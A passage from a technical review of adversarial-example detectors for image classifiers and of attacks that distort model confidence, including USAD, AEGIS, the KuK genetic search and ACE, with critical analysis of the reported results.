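They also proposed a stricter way to count success, in which an attack succeeds only if it changes the label and escapes detection. If it changes the label on 60% of images and the detector misses 20% of those, the joint success rate is 12%. They report this rate at the threshold where it equals the share of clean images that the detector rejects. The rate falls when fewer attacks change the label as well as when the detector catches more of them, so it is not comparable with an AUROC computed only on attacks that changed the label.

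Early detectors generally failed against attacks designed to evade them, but Malinin and Gales report that Prior Networks were hard to evade even for attackers with full knowledge of the detector. They also report that Prior Networks detected ordinary attacks much better than dropout did.

### USAD: testing a batch

A single image gives little evidence, so *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests many at once. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images, collects a batch of incoming images, and asks whether the two groups could have come from the same source. USAD flags the whole batch or none of it. Zhou and colleagues present it as a monitor that triggers closer checks, not as a replacement for detectors that judge each image.

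USAD uses the classifier's features from just before the last layer and computes two statistics. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how spread out the features are. With $k(a, b) = \exp(-\lVert a - b \rVert^2 / b_0^2)$ as the similarity of two feature vectors, where $b_0$ is a fixed scale, the spread of a group is one minus the average similarity between pairs:

$$V(Z) = 1 - \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\, k\left(f(z_i), f(z_j)\right), \qquad \mathrm{VD} = \left(V(X) - V(Y)\right)^2$$

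Here $f$ gives the features, $X$ is the reference set and $Y$ is the batch. The square makes VD large whether the batch is more spread out or more tightly clustered than clean images.

Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) measures sensitivity to noise. USAD makes 200 copies of each image and adds faint random noise to each copy, with a standard deviation of one intensity level out of 255. It then computes a covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together across the copies, and compares the batch's matrices with those of the reference set.

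USAD combines VD and PCD into one number, using weights that account for how strongly the two vary together on clean data. To set the threshold, it pools the reference images and the batch, reshuffles them into two new groups 100 times, and recomputes the number each time. If the batch is clean, the original split should give a value similar to those from the reshuffled splits. USAD flags the batch when its value exceeds the 95th percentile of the reshuffled values, which limits false alarms to 5% of clean batches.

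Test power is the share of adversarial batches that a test flags. The table gives USAD's power in per cent on batches of 50 successful adversarial examples at each L-infinity budget:

| Network and attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 3/255 | 4/255 | 5/255 to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 30 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, BIM | 22 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
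| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 53 | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FGSM | 81 | 84 | 86 | 99 | 100 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, PGD | 66 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, AutoAttack | 75 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, BIM | 20 | 63 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 64 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, FGSM | 14 | 31 | 62 | 97 | 100 |
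| ResNet-50 on ImageNet, PGD | 22 | 81 | 93 | 99 | 100 |

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, USAD flagged every batch at every budget tested. Against PGD at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, batches of only 10 images were enough for a power of 100%, compared with 29% for SAMMD, an earlier test that compares average features. USAD's power at very small budgets is less certain. For PGD at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues report 93% in their main results but 76% to 78% in later experiments with 100 reference images.

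#### What USAD detects

Zhou and colleagues argue that PCD works because adversarial examples lie near the boundary and are therefore unusually sensitive to noise. In an artificial two-dimensional problem, PCD was 1.64 when the points were 0.02 from the boundary and zero to four decimal places when they were 0.5 away. Among real attacks with a budget of 1/255, FGSM produced the examples closest to the boundary on average, and PCD detected them best.

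This explanation is less convincing at larger budgets. PCD's power against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 rose from 22% at 1/255 to nearly 100% at 3/255, even though a larger budget lets the attack push examples further past the boundary. PCD responds to any difference in how features react to noise, so it may be detecting examples that are unusually stable. Zhou and colleagues cannot rule out this possibility because they measured boundary distances only at 1/255. If it is correct, USAD works partly for a different reason than the one they give, and confident adversarial examples are less of a problem for it than for older detectors.

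A batch test has its own weakness, which is dilution. The table shows how often each test flagged batches of 50 containing different shares of PGD examples at 4/255, in per cent:

| Share of adversarial examples | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 | 6 |
| PCD alone | 100 | 36 | 14 | 7 | 6 |
| USAD | 100 | 100 | 90 | 35 | 4 |

Combining VD and PCD into USAD made the test worse here. At a 20% share, VD alone had more than twice the power of USAD, because PCD added mostly noise. VD also takes about an eighth of the time on CIFAR-10 (0.016 seconds per batch, compared with 0.13).

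Larger batches help only up to a point. For $n$ reference images and $m$ queries, the precision of the test depends on the effective sample size $nm/(n+m)$. Detecting half the share of adversarial examples equally well requires about four times the effective sample size. With 100 reference images, raising the batch from 50 to 1,000 increases the effective size only from 33 to 91, and no batch can raise it above 100. This fits the measurements at a budget of 8/255. When 10% of the batch was adversarial, power rose from 65% to 96% as the batch grew from 50 to 1,000. At 5% it rose from 15% to 40%, and at 1% or 2% it stayed near the false-alarm rate. USAD is therefore unlikely to detect an attacker who sends one adversarial image among a hundred ordinary ones.

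USAD also tests for any change in spread or sensitivity, not specifically for attacks, so clean images that differ slightly from the original data can also trigger it. On CIFAR-10.1, a later set of clean photographs meant to match CIFAR-10, PCD flagged 7.8% of batches and VD flagged 9.8%, compared with the intended 5%. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1% of these batches still caught over 99% of the PGD batches, so the problem looks manageable for small natural shifts.

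When attackers know the detector, its performance depends on which attack they use. Zhou and colleagues modified PGD to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the USAD statistic. This reduced USAD's power from 100% to 82% on batches of 10, but batches of 30 restored it to 100%. A modified Carlini–Wagner attack reduced USAD's detection rate to 45% even on batches of 50. In the same experiment, PFD, a recent detector that judges single images, caught none of the examples designed to evade it.

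### AEGIS: evidence about the attack

*AEGIS* works on single images and disturbs each one in several ways. Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet (2026) test it on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, against five kinds of attack: FGSM, PGD, patch attacks (which alter one small region), functional attacks (which change properties such as texture) and geometric attacks (which rotate, shift or warp the image).

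The system has three stages:

- A network trained on clean and attacked images sorts each input into one of six categories: clean or one of the five attacks.
- A second stage makes 10 altered copies of the image with flips, shifts, changes in brightness, blur, masked areas and JPEG compression. It runs the classifier on each copy and computes five numbers.
- An evidential classifier turns those five numbers into a final category and an uncertainty score.

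Two of the five numbers closely resemble the dropout measures. FlipScore is the share of altered copies labeled differently from the original image, which is VRO with altered images instead of altered networks. Inconsistency is the share of copies whose label differs from the most common one, which corresponds to VR. Two others measure how similar the original's internal features are to the copies' average, at an early and a middle layer.

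The fifth number, which Boughdiri and colleagues call predictive entropy, is actually the average entropy of the copies' individual predictions, so it stays low when those predictions are confident but disagree. FlipScore and Inconsistency would still reflect the disagreement, so this limitation matters less in AEGIS than it would in a detector that used only entropy.

The evidential classifier uses a Dirichlet distribution, as a Prior Network does. It outputs an amount of evidence $e_i \geq 0$ for each of the $K = 6$ categories and computes

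$$\alpha_i = e_i + 1, \qquad S = \sum_i \alpha_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

With no evidence, $S$ is 6, every category has a probability of one sixth, and the uncertainty $u$ is 1. With 54 units of evidence for PGD and none for anything else, $S$ is 60, the probability of PGD is 92% and $u$ is 0.1. A user can reject images whose $u$ exceeds a threshold. AEGIS's $u$ measures uncertainty about the type of attack, which is separate from the image classifier's uncertainty about what the picture shows. High uncertainty in the image classifier can be the reason AEGIS labels a picture adversarial with a low $u$.

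AEGIS had an AUROC of 96.1% for FGSM, 94.2% for PGD, 91.0% for patches, 89.4% for functional attacks and 88.3% for geometric ones. Its AUROC was 86.5% for PGD combined with rotation or scaling, combinations not used in its training, and about 84% to 86% for AutoAttack, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool.

These figures are hard to interpret because the description of the system contradicts itself. Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained the evidential classifier only on clean images, but it assigns images to five kinds of attack, which it could not have learned without examples of them. The final classifier receives only the five instability numbers, so removing the first stage should not change its output, but in their tests this lowered the AUROC from 92.1% to 87.5%. Removing the instability numbers should leave the final classifier with no input, but they still report an AUROC of 88.7%.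 The tested system must differ from the described one, and without knowing how, readers cannot tell what each part detects.

### Which patterns each design should miss

The table shows what each detector measures and which uncommon adversarial examples should escape it. As before, the first letter refers to PCS and the second to VRO, so the model's prediction on an HL example is confident and stable. The last column is predicted from the detectors' designs, not measured.

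| Detector | What it measures, directly or in effect | Adversarial examples that should escape |
|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | Softmax variance over dropout runs, and density of internal features | HL and LL if their features are typical of the wrong class; also HH if the runs all agree on another label |
| Gong and colleagues | Traces of known attacks in the pixels; no measure of uncertainty | Any pattern, if the attack or its budget is unfamiliar |
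| Mutation-based detection | Label changes across altered networks, much like VRO | HL and LL |
| Feature squeezing | Change in probabilities when the image changes, which also depends on PCS | HL and HH, unless squeezing shifts the logits a great deal |
| Prior Networks | Entropy or mutual information from one run; low entropy goes with high PCS | HL and HH |
| USAD | Spread of features in a batch, and their response to noise | No single corner; examples that match clean images on both counts, or that are rare in the batch |
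| AEGIS | Label changes, feature shifts and average entropy across altered images | HL, if also stable when the image changes |

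## Searching for inputs with uncommon uncertainty patterns

Common attacks mostly produce adversarial examples with a low PCS and a high VRO. To produce the other combinations, Zhang and colleagues built KuK (short for "to Know the UnKnown"), a tool that alters an image at random and keeps the alterations that move it toward a chosen combination. It found inputs with every uncommon pattern, though only one confident and stable adversarial example for LeNet-5. Later methods follow gradients instead and can distort a classifier's uncertainty with much smaller changes, often without altering any labels.

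### The genetic search

KuK is a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly scoring them and combining the best. Each search starts from a seed, a clean image that the network labels correctly, and aims for one corner:

1. Make 100 copies of the seed and add different random noise to each.
2. Find the PCS, VRO and label of every copy, and stop if one of them meets the target.
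3. Give each copy a fitness score, draw two random groups from the population, and take the fittest copy from each group (tournament selection).
4. Combine the two winners by swapping pixels at random positions (crossover).
5. Add white noise to the new images (mutation).
6. Return to step 2, for at most 50 rounds.

No pixel may differ from the seed by more than 0.3. Crossover can't break this limit, because every pixel in the new image comes from a copy that already met it. Zhang and colleagues left out rotations and shifts, since swapping pixels between differently rotated copies could produce a meaningless image.

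They set the crossover rate to 0.5 and the mutation rate to 0.005. If the mutation rate is the chance of changing each pixel value, a mutation alters only about 15 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so most of the variety has to come from the initial noise and crossover.

Random search suits VRO because it doesn't need a gradient. VRO is a count of labels, and a tiny change to the image usually leaves that count unchanged, so there is no useful gradient. But random search takes a lot of computation. With 100 dropout runs per image, one search can need 100 × 50 × 101 = 505,000 runs of the network.

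### Fitness scores in stages

PCS and VRO tend to move in opposite directions, which makes it hard to lower both or raise both at once. KuK therefore works on PCS first and on VRO afterwards. The cut-offs for low and high are the same as before: 0.3 and 0.7 for PCS, and 0.4 and 0.6 for VRO. The table gives the scores for three of the four targets:

| Target | Score at first | Score once some image has the right PCS |
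|---|---|---|
| LL, any label | Minus PCS | 1 if PCS is low, minus VRO |
| HH, any label | PCS | 1 if PCS is high, plus VRO |
| LH, benign | 1 if benign, minus PCS | 1 if benign, plus 1 if PCS is low, plus VR |

VRO lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus of 1 keeps an image with the wrong PCS from outscoring one with the right PCS. The formula for LH contains VR, although Zhang and colleagues describe this stage as raising VRO. That may be a misprint, but it would matter little because VRO is never below VR.

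The fourth target, an adversarial example in HL, is the hardest because it has to look like an ordinary benign image in both respects. Its score has three stages:

- While every image in the population is benign, the score is minus PCS, which drives the population toward the decision boundary.
- Once some image is adversarial, and as long as no image has a high PCS, the score is 1 for an adversarial example plus PCS. The search now moves away from the boundary on the wrong side.
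- After that, the score is 1 for an adversarial example, plus 1 for a high PCS, minus VRO.

An invented search shows how the numbers work:

| Stage | Best image | PCS | VRO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right label, confident | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 1 | Right label, near a tie | 0.04 | 0.50 | −0.04 |
| 2 | Wrong label, near a tie | 0.05 | 0.75 | 1.05 |
| 2 | Wrong label, fairly confident | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
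| 3 | Wrong label, confident | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Wrong label, confident and stable | 0.97 | 0.38 | 1.62 |

A minimum-distance attack would have stopped at the third row, but KuK passes through the common pattern for adversarial examples to reach the opposite corner.

As published, the third stage has a flaw because it begins when any image has a high PCS, even a benign one. Suppose the population contains a benign image with a PCS of 0.95 and a VRO of 0.05, and an adversarial example with a PCS of 0.05 and a VRO of 0.75. The benign image scores 0.95 and the adversarial example only 0.25, so selection would favour the benign image and push the search back towards its starting point. The first stage makes this less likely by lowering PCS across the population, but one remaining image with a high PCS is enough to cause the problem. Starting the third stage only when an adversarial example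 has a high PCS would fix it.

### What KuK found

Zhang and colleagues ran KuK from 200 seeds per network, once for each target. The table counts the images that met their target:

| Network | LL benign | LL adversarial | HH benign | HH adversarial | LH benign | HL adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 124 | 18 | 130 | 46 | 172 | 1 |
| NIN | 176 | 22 | 10 | 184 | 58 | 165 |
| ResNet-20 | 168 | 32 | 11 | 181 | 67 | 93 |
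| MobileNet | 83 | 5 | 70 | 11 | 152 | 74 |

The search success rate ranged from 49% on MobileNet to 77% on NIN. About 60% of the resulting images are benign, so test results on the pooled data depend heavily on false alarms as well as misses.

The HH adversarial examples for NIN are the oddest group. Their mean PCS is 0.922, so the full network predicts the wrong label with very high confidence, yet on average 91% of dropout runs give a different label. A detector that uses VRO would catch these examples easily, but one that uses PCS would not.

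Most LL images are benign, and Zhang and colleagues infer that a low VRO is a better sign of a benign example than a high PCS. But the search method could also explain why most of these images are benign. Every search starts from a benign seed, the LL score does not depend on the label, and KuK stops at the first image that qualifies. KuK can reach a near-tie without crossing the decision boundary.

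They do not explain why LeNet-5 yielded only one HL adversarial example. A likely reason is that its VRO is high even on clean digits, averaging 0.312, which is not far below the 0.4 cut-off. By comparison, clean images on NIN average 0.054.

That difference also makes the successes on NIN less alarming than those on MobileNet. The 165 HL adversarial examples for NIN have a mean PCS of 0.981, above the 0.953 of clean images, but their mean VRO is 0.245, more than four times the clean average. A detector with a VRO threshold chosen for NIN might still flag many of them. On MobileNet, the HL adversarial examples are harder to tell from clean images by VRO, averaging 0.328 compared with 0.337 for clean images, and their mean PCS is 0.915, above the clean average of 0.788. KuK stops once VRO is below 0.4, so its results do not show how much further it could have lowered VRO.

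### Cut-offs, chance and missing comparisons

Zhang and colleagues applied the same four cut-offs to every network, basing them on their own results. They acknowledge that this choice could affect the yields, but defend it by noting that KuK's images turned out similar to the earlier groups, with a PCS well above 0.9 on three networks where 0.7 would have been enough. This defence is reasonable for PCS but not for VRO, where some groups are almost exactly at the cut-off. For example, the LH benign images for LeNet-5 have a mean VRO of 0.609, against a required 0.6.

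Some of those images probably qualified partly by chance. VRO is estimated from a limited number of dropout runs, 50 for LeNet-5. An image that would change label in 55% of an unlimited number of runs will exceed 60% in about one in five batches of 50 runs. KuK can examine 100 images in each round and needs only one to pass. Zhang and colleagues say they tested that their numbers of runs give a stable VRO, but a search that picks the highest of many slightly noisy scores will still favour images that scored high by chance. Measuring VRO again on the finished images, with fresh dropout runs, would show how many really have the uncertainty pattern they were selected for.

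The study also lacks a count of how many uncommon inputs the older tools had already found. For the testing tools, the answer must be quite a lot. DeepHunter, guided by neuron coverage, produced 9,110 adversarial examples for NIN, with a mean PCS of 0.608 and a variance of 0.110. These two figures are enough for a lower limit. For a PCS of $s$, the quantity $s(s - 0.7)$ is never positive up to 0.7 and never exceeds 0.3 above it. Its average over DeepHunter's examples is

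$$0.110 + 0.608^2 - 0.7 \times 0.608 \approx 0.054$$

so at least 0.054/0.3, or 18%, of them had a PCS above 0.7. That is over 1,600 confident adversarial examples, compared with 349 from KuK on the same network. DeepHunter started from more seeds and did not aim for any corner, so KuK is still the better tool for producing a particular pattern. But the claim that existing techniques largely miss these patterns is true mainly of the attacks.

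Zhang and colleagues also did not compare KuK with random noise. Some seeds may have produced a qualifying image in the first population, before any selection.

### Large changes and unchecked labels

The limit of 0.3 per pixel is given without a pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 255, it would be less than one intensity level, far too little for random noise to change so many labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be about 76 levels, nearly ten times the limit of 8/255 that Feng and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. On the scale from −1 to 1 that some networks use, it would still be about 38 levels.

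Changes of that size can alter what a picture shows. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this on MNIST, where 0.3 is a common limit on the size of a change. Their algorithm changed each digit toward a similar-looking digit of another class, and 40 people labelled the results. An image counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a limit of 0.3, the algorithm succeeded on 21% of images, and one of the researchers, altering images by hand, succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

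Colour images can need smaller changes. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and a change of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

In those cases, someone designed the change to alter the picture's meaning. KuK's noise is not designed to do this, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that a random change of 16/255 is meaningless to a viewer. KuK's images are therefore more likely to look grainy than to look like something else. The limit is also only a maximum, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how large the final changes were.

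A person still needs to look at the generated images. KuK assumes that the seed's label remains correct, but if the noise hides the object, a "wrong" predicted label is not much of a defect and a low PCS is appropriate. Zhang and colleagues avoided rotations to keep the images recognisable, but they report no human check.

Such checks do find problems. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) examined five test generators, not including KuK, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. An image counted as valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images, but people did not always give an image the same label as its seed. The validators matched human judgement 78% of the time and did worse on more detailed images, so they can't fully replace people.

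Riccio and Tonella also doubt that tools that edit raw pixels produce images like those a camera would take, unless the camera is faulty. They consider such tools better suited to security testing. Their doubt weakens Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that uncommon inputs could occur widely in the real world. Such inputs might still be widespread, but images made by adding noise to clean photographs are poor evidence of that.

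### Changing confidence without changing the label

An attacker who has gradients can move confidence much more cheaply than KuK does. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, introduced ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which makes a classifier less sure when it is right and more sure when it is wrong. If $\kappa(x)$ is the confidence in the predicted label, ACE takes one step:

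$$x' = x \mp \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \kappa(x)\right)$$

The sign is minus for a correct prediction and plus for a wrong one. If the step changes the predicted label, ACE halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, it returns the original image. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone will not reveal the attack.

The damage appears when a user accepts confident predictions and sets the others aside. Galil and El-Yaniv ranked ImageNet photographs by the network's confidence, measured the error rate among the top-ranked share, and averaged it over all possible shares. The table shows this average as a percentage. The attacker could not see inside the target network, so it took gradients from a group of substitute ResNet50 networks.

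| Network | Source of confidence | No attack | ACE, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Softmax | 7.0 | 43.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Softmax | 6.9 | 18.5 |
| MobileNetV2 | Softmax | 9.0 | 23.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | Predictive entropy, 30 dropout runs | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Five ResNet50s | Deep ensemble | 6.4 | 27.9 |

An ε of 0.005 on a 0-to-1 scale is little more than one intensity level, and a sixtieth of KuK's limit if KuK used the same scale. Nearly all of EfficientNet-B0's 20% most confident predictions were wrong after an attack of this size with full access to the model. ACE can work with such small changes because it doesn't need to move inputs across a decision boundary. Partial success also helps, since giving one wrong prediction more confidence than one right prediction does some harm.

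Dropout gave only slight protection, and 30 runs were no better than 10. Attacking the plain network's softmax output damaged dropout's entropy more than attacking that entropy directly, except at very small ε. So a change aimed at the single-run score can also affect the dropout score.

ACE produces benign examples with a low PCS, which belong in the LH or LL corner. It also produces confident mistakes, but these are not adversarial examples in the sense used here, because the classifier had already mislabelled those photographs before the attack. A confidence threshold will still pass them.

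ACE needs each image's true label to set the direction of its step. Galil and El-Yaniv concede that this is a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest that a more accurate model could supply the labels. An attacker might also not care whether the predictions are correct. For example, someone who wants a lender to make bad loans could raise the model's confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal.

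Later work extended the idea. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes four kinds of attack that leave the predicted label unchanged. The first raises the classifier's confidence, the second lowers it, the third randomises it, and the fourth makes it differ as much as possible from the classifier's accuracy. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) applies the first two to graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them.

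### Making every prediction look certain

An attacker who only wants to raise confidence does not need true labels. Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, tested three ways of doing this on CIFAR-10, with PGD budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. One minimises the variance across dropout runs. The other two minimise

$$-\log \bar p_c(x + \delta)$$

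where $\bar p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ averaged over the runs. The stabilising attack takes the most likely class as $c$, whether or not it is correct. The auto-target attack, which Carlini and Wagner used earlier against dropout detection, takes the most likely wrong class.

The stabilising attack generally reduced uncertainty most, and accuracy did not fall. The auto-target attack is the closest of the three to KuK's HL target, because it makes the dropout runs predict the same wrong label. Under this attack, the variance first rose as the predictions changed from right to wrong, then fell as they settled on the new label. KuK's three stages follow much the same pattern. Ledda and colleagues warn that attack software that saves the first misclassified image will save one from the uncertain phase, even if the attack would have gone on to produce a confident one.

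The attacks were also tested on images from outside the training data. In a mix of 600 CIFAR-10 and 900 CIFAR-100 photographs, classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 were at first less sure about the CIFAR-100 images, as they should be. Under stronger attacks they became less sure about the CIFAR-10 images instead, so a user who discarded the most uncertain images would have thrown out the CIFAR-10 images first.

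Ledda and colleagues call deep ensembles the least robust method they tested and dropout the most robust. At 8/255, the variance fell to around 0.000001 for ensembles and 0.0001 for networks trained with dropout. This ranking means less than it seems to, because a variance of 0.0001 is a standard deviation of 0.01, and runs that close already look certain. Still, it fits the ACE results fairly well. In those results, average error under attack rose more than fourfold for the ensemble and a little over twofold for the dropout network, although the networks differed and the ensemble's attacker had a closely matching substitute.

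### Confidence in models that answer questions

The same weakness affects newer systems that write text. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, that answer questions about images. They altered only the image, by at most 8/255, and rejected any alteration that changed even one character of the answer.

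The seven confidence signals tested included the probability of the answer's words and small classifiers that read the model's internal activations. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. For every combination of the four models and three question sets, the median AUROC was between 72% and 83% on clean images and 9% or lower under attack. Of the 84 individual results under attack, 83 were below the 50% expected from guessing.

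Those figures, like ACE, assume that the attacker knows which answers are right. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also tried an attacker who does not know, and who lowers confidence where it was high and raises it where it was low. For the two signals they could test fairly, AUROC fell to between 26% and 46%, so confidence became misleading even though the attacker had no true answers. A weaker result is expected here because the attacker inherits the model's mistakes about which answers are right. If the clean ranking has an AUROC of 80%, for example, reversing it exactly gives 20%.

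When Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept the full set of word probabilities close to the original, as well as keeping the answer the same, 62% of the effect remained. Shifts in the probabilities of the words not chosen, which can be large even when the answer stays the same, therefore don't explain most of the effect. Much of the distortion must lie in internal features that the output barely reflects.

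### Raising and lowering uncertainty

It is unclear whether uncertainty is generally easier to raise or to lower. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) found it easier to raise when they attacked a small Bayesian neural network trained on MNIST digits. An L2 change of 0.5 raised the entropy of digits so much that entropy became nearly useless for telling them from unfamiliar images. Lowering entropy was harder, whether the attack targeted entropy directly or a chosen set of class probabilities.

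However, this comparison changes both the attack and the dataset. Arce and colleagues raised entropy on digits and lowered it on notMNIST, a set of letters from A to J that the network had never seen. The letters may have been harder to attack because they were unfamiliar, not because lowering entropy is hard. Running both attacks on both datasets would separate the two explanations.

The same paper has an example in which raising uncertainty is difficult. In a linear regression with two inputs and 10 training points, the attack's goal was to quadruple a prediction's variance. For a point in the middle of the training data, moving the input by 1, the inputs' standard deviation, was not enough. A classifier's entropy rises near the boundary between two classes, which may be close to the input. This regression has no boundaries and assumes the same noise everywhere, so the attack can only add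 uncertainty by moving the input away from the training data.

KuK's results do not favour one direction either. On LeNet-5 and MobileNet, it produced more benign images with high uncertainty than adversarial images with low uncertainty (172 against 1, and 152 against 74). On NIN and ResNet-20, it produced more of the adversarial images (58 against 165, and 67 against 93), even though those must also be misclassified.

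The source of the uncertainty can matter more than its direction. Ledda and colleagues attacked a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. Minimising variance worked poorly along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly from one pixel to the next. They removed that uncertainty only by pushing the network to label the whole picture as background, which meant abandoning the original labels.

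## How defences and test selection handle uncommon patterns

Zhang and colleagues tried seven defences on the inputs KuK found, and most did far worse on them than on ordinary attacks. Test selection has a similar weakness because engineers often use uncertainty to decide which test images to label by hand. In both cases, much of the measured failure results from how the researchers chose the inputs.

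### Seven defences on KuK's inputs

The common data for each network were its 9,000 clean benign images and 9,000 of the adversarial examples from the four attacks. The uncommon data were KuK's finds, between 395 and 615 images per network. The table gives the share of all inputs, benign and adversarial together, that each defence handled correctly, in per cent, first on common and then on uncommon data:

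| Defence | NIN | ResNet-20 | LeNet-5 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit classifier | 94.4 → 25.5 | 95.8 → 15.9 | 98.6 → 30.3 | – |
| Mutation-based detection | 97.5 → 5.5 | 98.5 → 10.1 | 97.0 → 39.0 | 86.5 → 54.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 90.5 → 66.3 | 88.1 → 63.7 | 97.3 → 32.7 | – |
| Defensive distillation | 93.0 → 78.6 | 91.3 → 77.3 | 98.5 → 96.3 | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.6 → 76.2 | 92.1 → 74.8 | 98.1 → 93.4 | – |
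| Input transformations | – | – | – | 70.2 → 66.0 |
| Pixel deflection | – | – | – | 78.2 → 68.8 |

The first three defences are detectors. Defensive distillation trains a new network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, and label smoothing trains on targets that give the correct class a probability slightly below 1. The last two defences alter the image before the network classifies it. Zhang and colleagues credit the logit classifier to Gong and colleagues, but Gong's detector used the image's pixels as input, so these results are weak evidence of how the original design would perform.

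Uncommon data bypass mutation-based detection on NIN 94.5% of the time, and common data 2.5%. The paper's introduction wrongly gives these rates as 97.5% and 5.5%, which are the defence's success rates on common and uncommon data respectively.

The abstract reports that the average success rate fell by 35%, but doesn't show the calculation. The mean drop is 43.4 percentage points on NIN, 44.8 on ResNet-20, 39.6 on LeNet-5 and 15.1 on MobileNet. These average 35.7, so the 35% is roughly a fall in percentage points, with each network counted equally. Averaging over all 18 pairings of defence and network gives 38 percentage points.

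### Why retrained networks lose less

Distillation and label smoothing lost 14 to 17 points on the two CIFAR-10 networks and less than 5 on LeNet-5. KuK chose its images by their PCS and VRO on the original network, but retraining changes the weights, so the same image may have an ordinary pattern on the new network. Zhang and colleagues think this happened to most of the LeNet-5 images.

The high scores of these two defences don't show that they are robust, since nobody attacked the retrained networks directly. Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation before the study. The common attacks were also an easy test. With Foolbox's defaults, they stop just across the original network's boundary, whereas KuK's confident examples lie further into the wrong region. Retraining therefore only has to move the boundary a little to restore the correct label for the common attacks.

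The benign images in the common data are also clean, while KuK's carry noise of up to 0.3 per pixel. A retrained network might be worse at noisy images, whatever the original network's uncertainty about them. A fair control would add the same amount of noise to the same seeds and keep the images that still show a common pattern. Without that control, the drop from 93.0% to 78.6% for distillation on NIN could come from the noise, the distance past the boundary or the uncertainty pattern.

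### Misses and false alarms in one figure

The success rate pools adversarial examples that a defence missed with benign images that it wrongly rejected or relabelled. This pooling matters more because the proportion of benign images varies. Half of the common data are benign, while the benign share of the uncommon data is 426 of 491 images for LeNet-5, 305 of 395 for MobileNet, 246 of 552 for ResNet-20 and 244 of 615 for NIN.

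Without a defence, the network scores 50% on the common data because it already labels every benign image correctly. On MobileNet's uncommon data, it scores 77% without a defence, higher than with any of the three defences tested there.

The totals still limit how many errors of each kind there could be. On LeNet-5, feature squeezing got about 330 images wrong, but only 65 of the images it checked were adversarial. At least 265 of its errors were therefore false alarms, affecting at least 62% of the benign images. This is a serious fault, but a different one from missing attacks.

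Mutation-based detection on NIN correctly identified only 34 of 615 images as adversarial or benign, so it must have missed at least 337 of the 371 adversarial examples and wrongly flagged at least 210 of the 244 benign images.

Zhang and colleagues give separate figures for adversarial examples in only two cases, both on LeNet-5. Distillation handled 90.8% of these examples and label smoothing 79.9%, compared with pooled scores of 96.3% and 93.4%. Label smoothing therefore failed on about 13 of the 65 adversarial examples, about three times the pooled failure rate.

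### How much of the failure is built in

Consider the simplest possible detector, which flags an image when its PCS is below 0.5. On NIN's uncommon data, it is right about the 22 adversarial examples with low PCS and the 10 benign images with high PCS, and wrong about everything else. It scores 32 out of 615, or 5.2%. Nobody needs to run this detector to find that out, because KuK's targets fix the answer in advance. The table compares such thresholds with the two detectors that Zhang and colleagues expected to depend on PCS and VRO, in per cent:

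| Detector | NIN | ResNet-20 | LeNet-5 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS threshold (implied by the targets) | 5.2 | 7.8 | 30.1 | 19.0 |
| VRO threshold (implied by the targets) | 58.5 | 63.2 | 34.6 | 23.8 |
| Logit classifier (measured) | 25.5 | 15.9 | 30.3 | – |
| Mutation-based detection (measured) | 5.5 | 10.1 | 39.0 | 54.9 |

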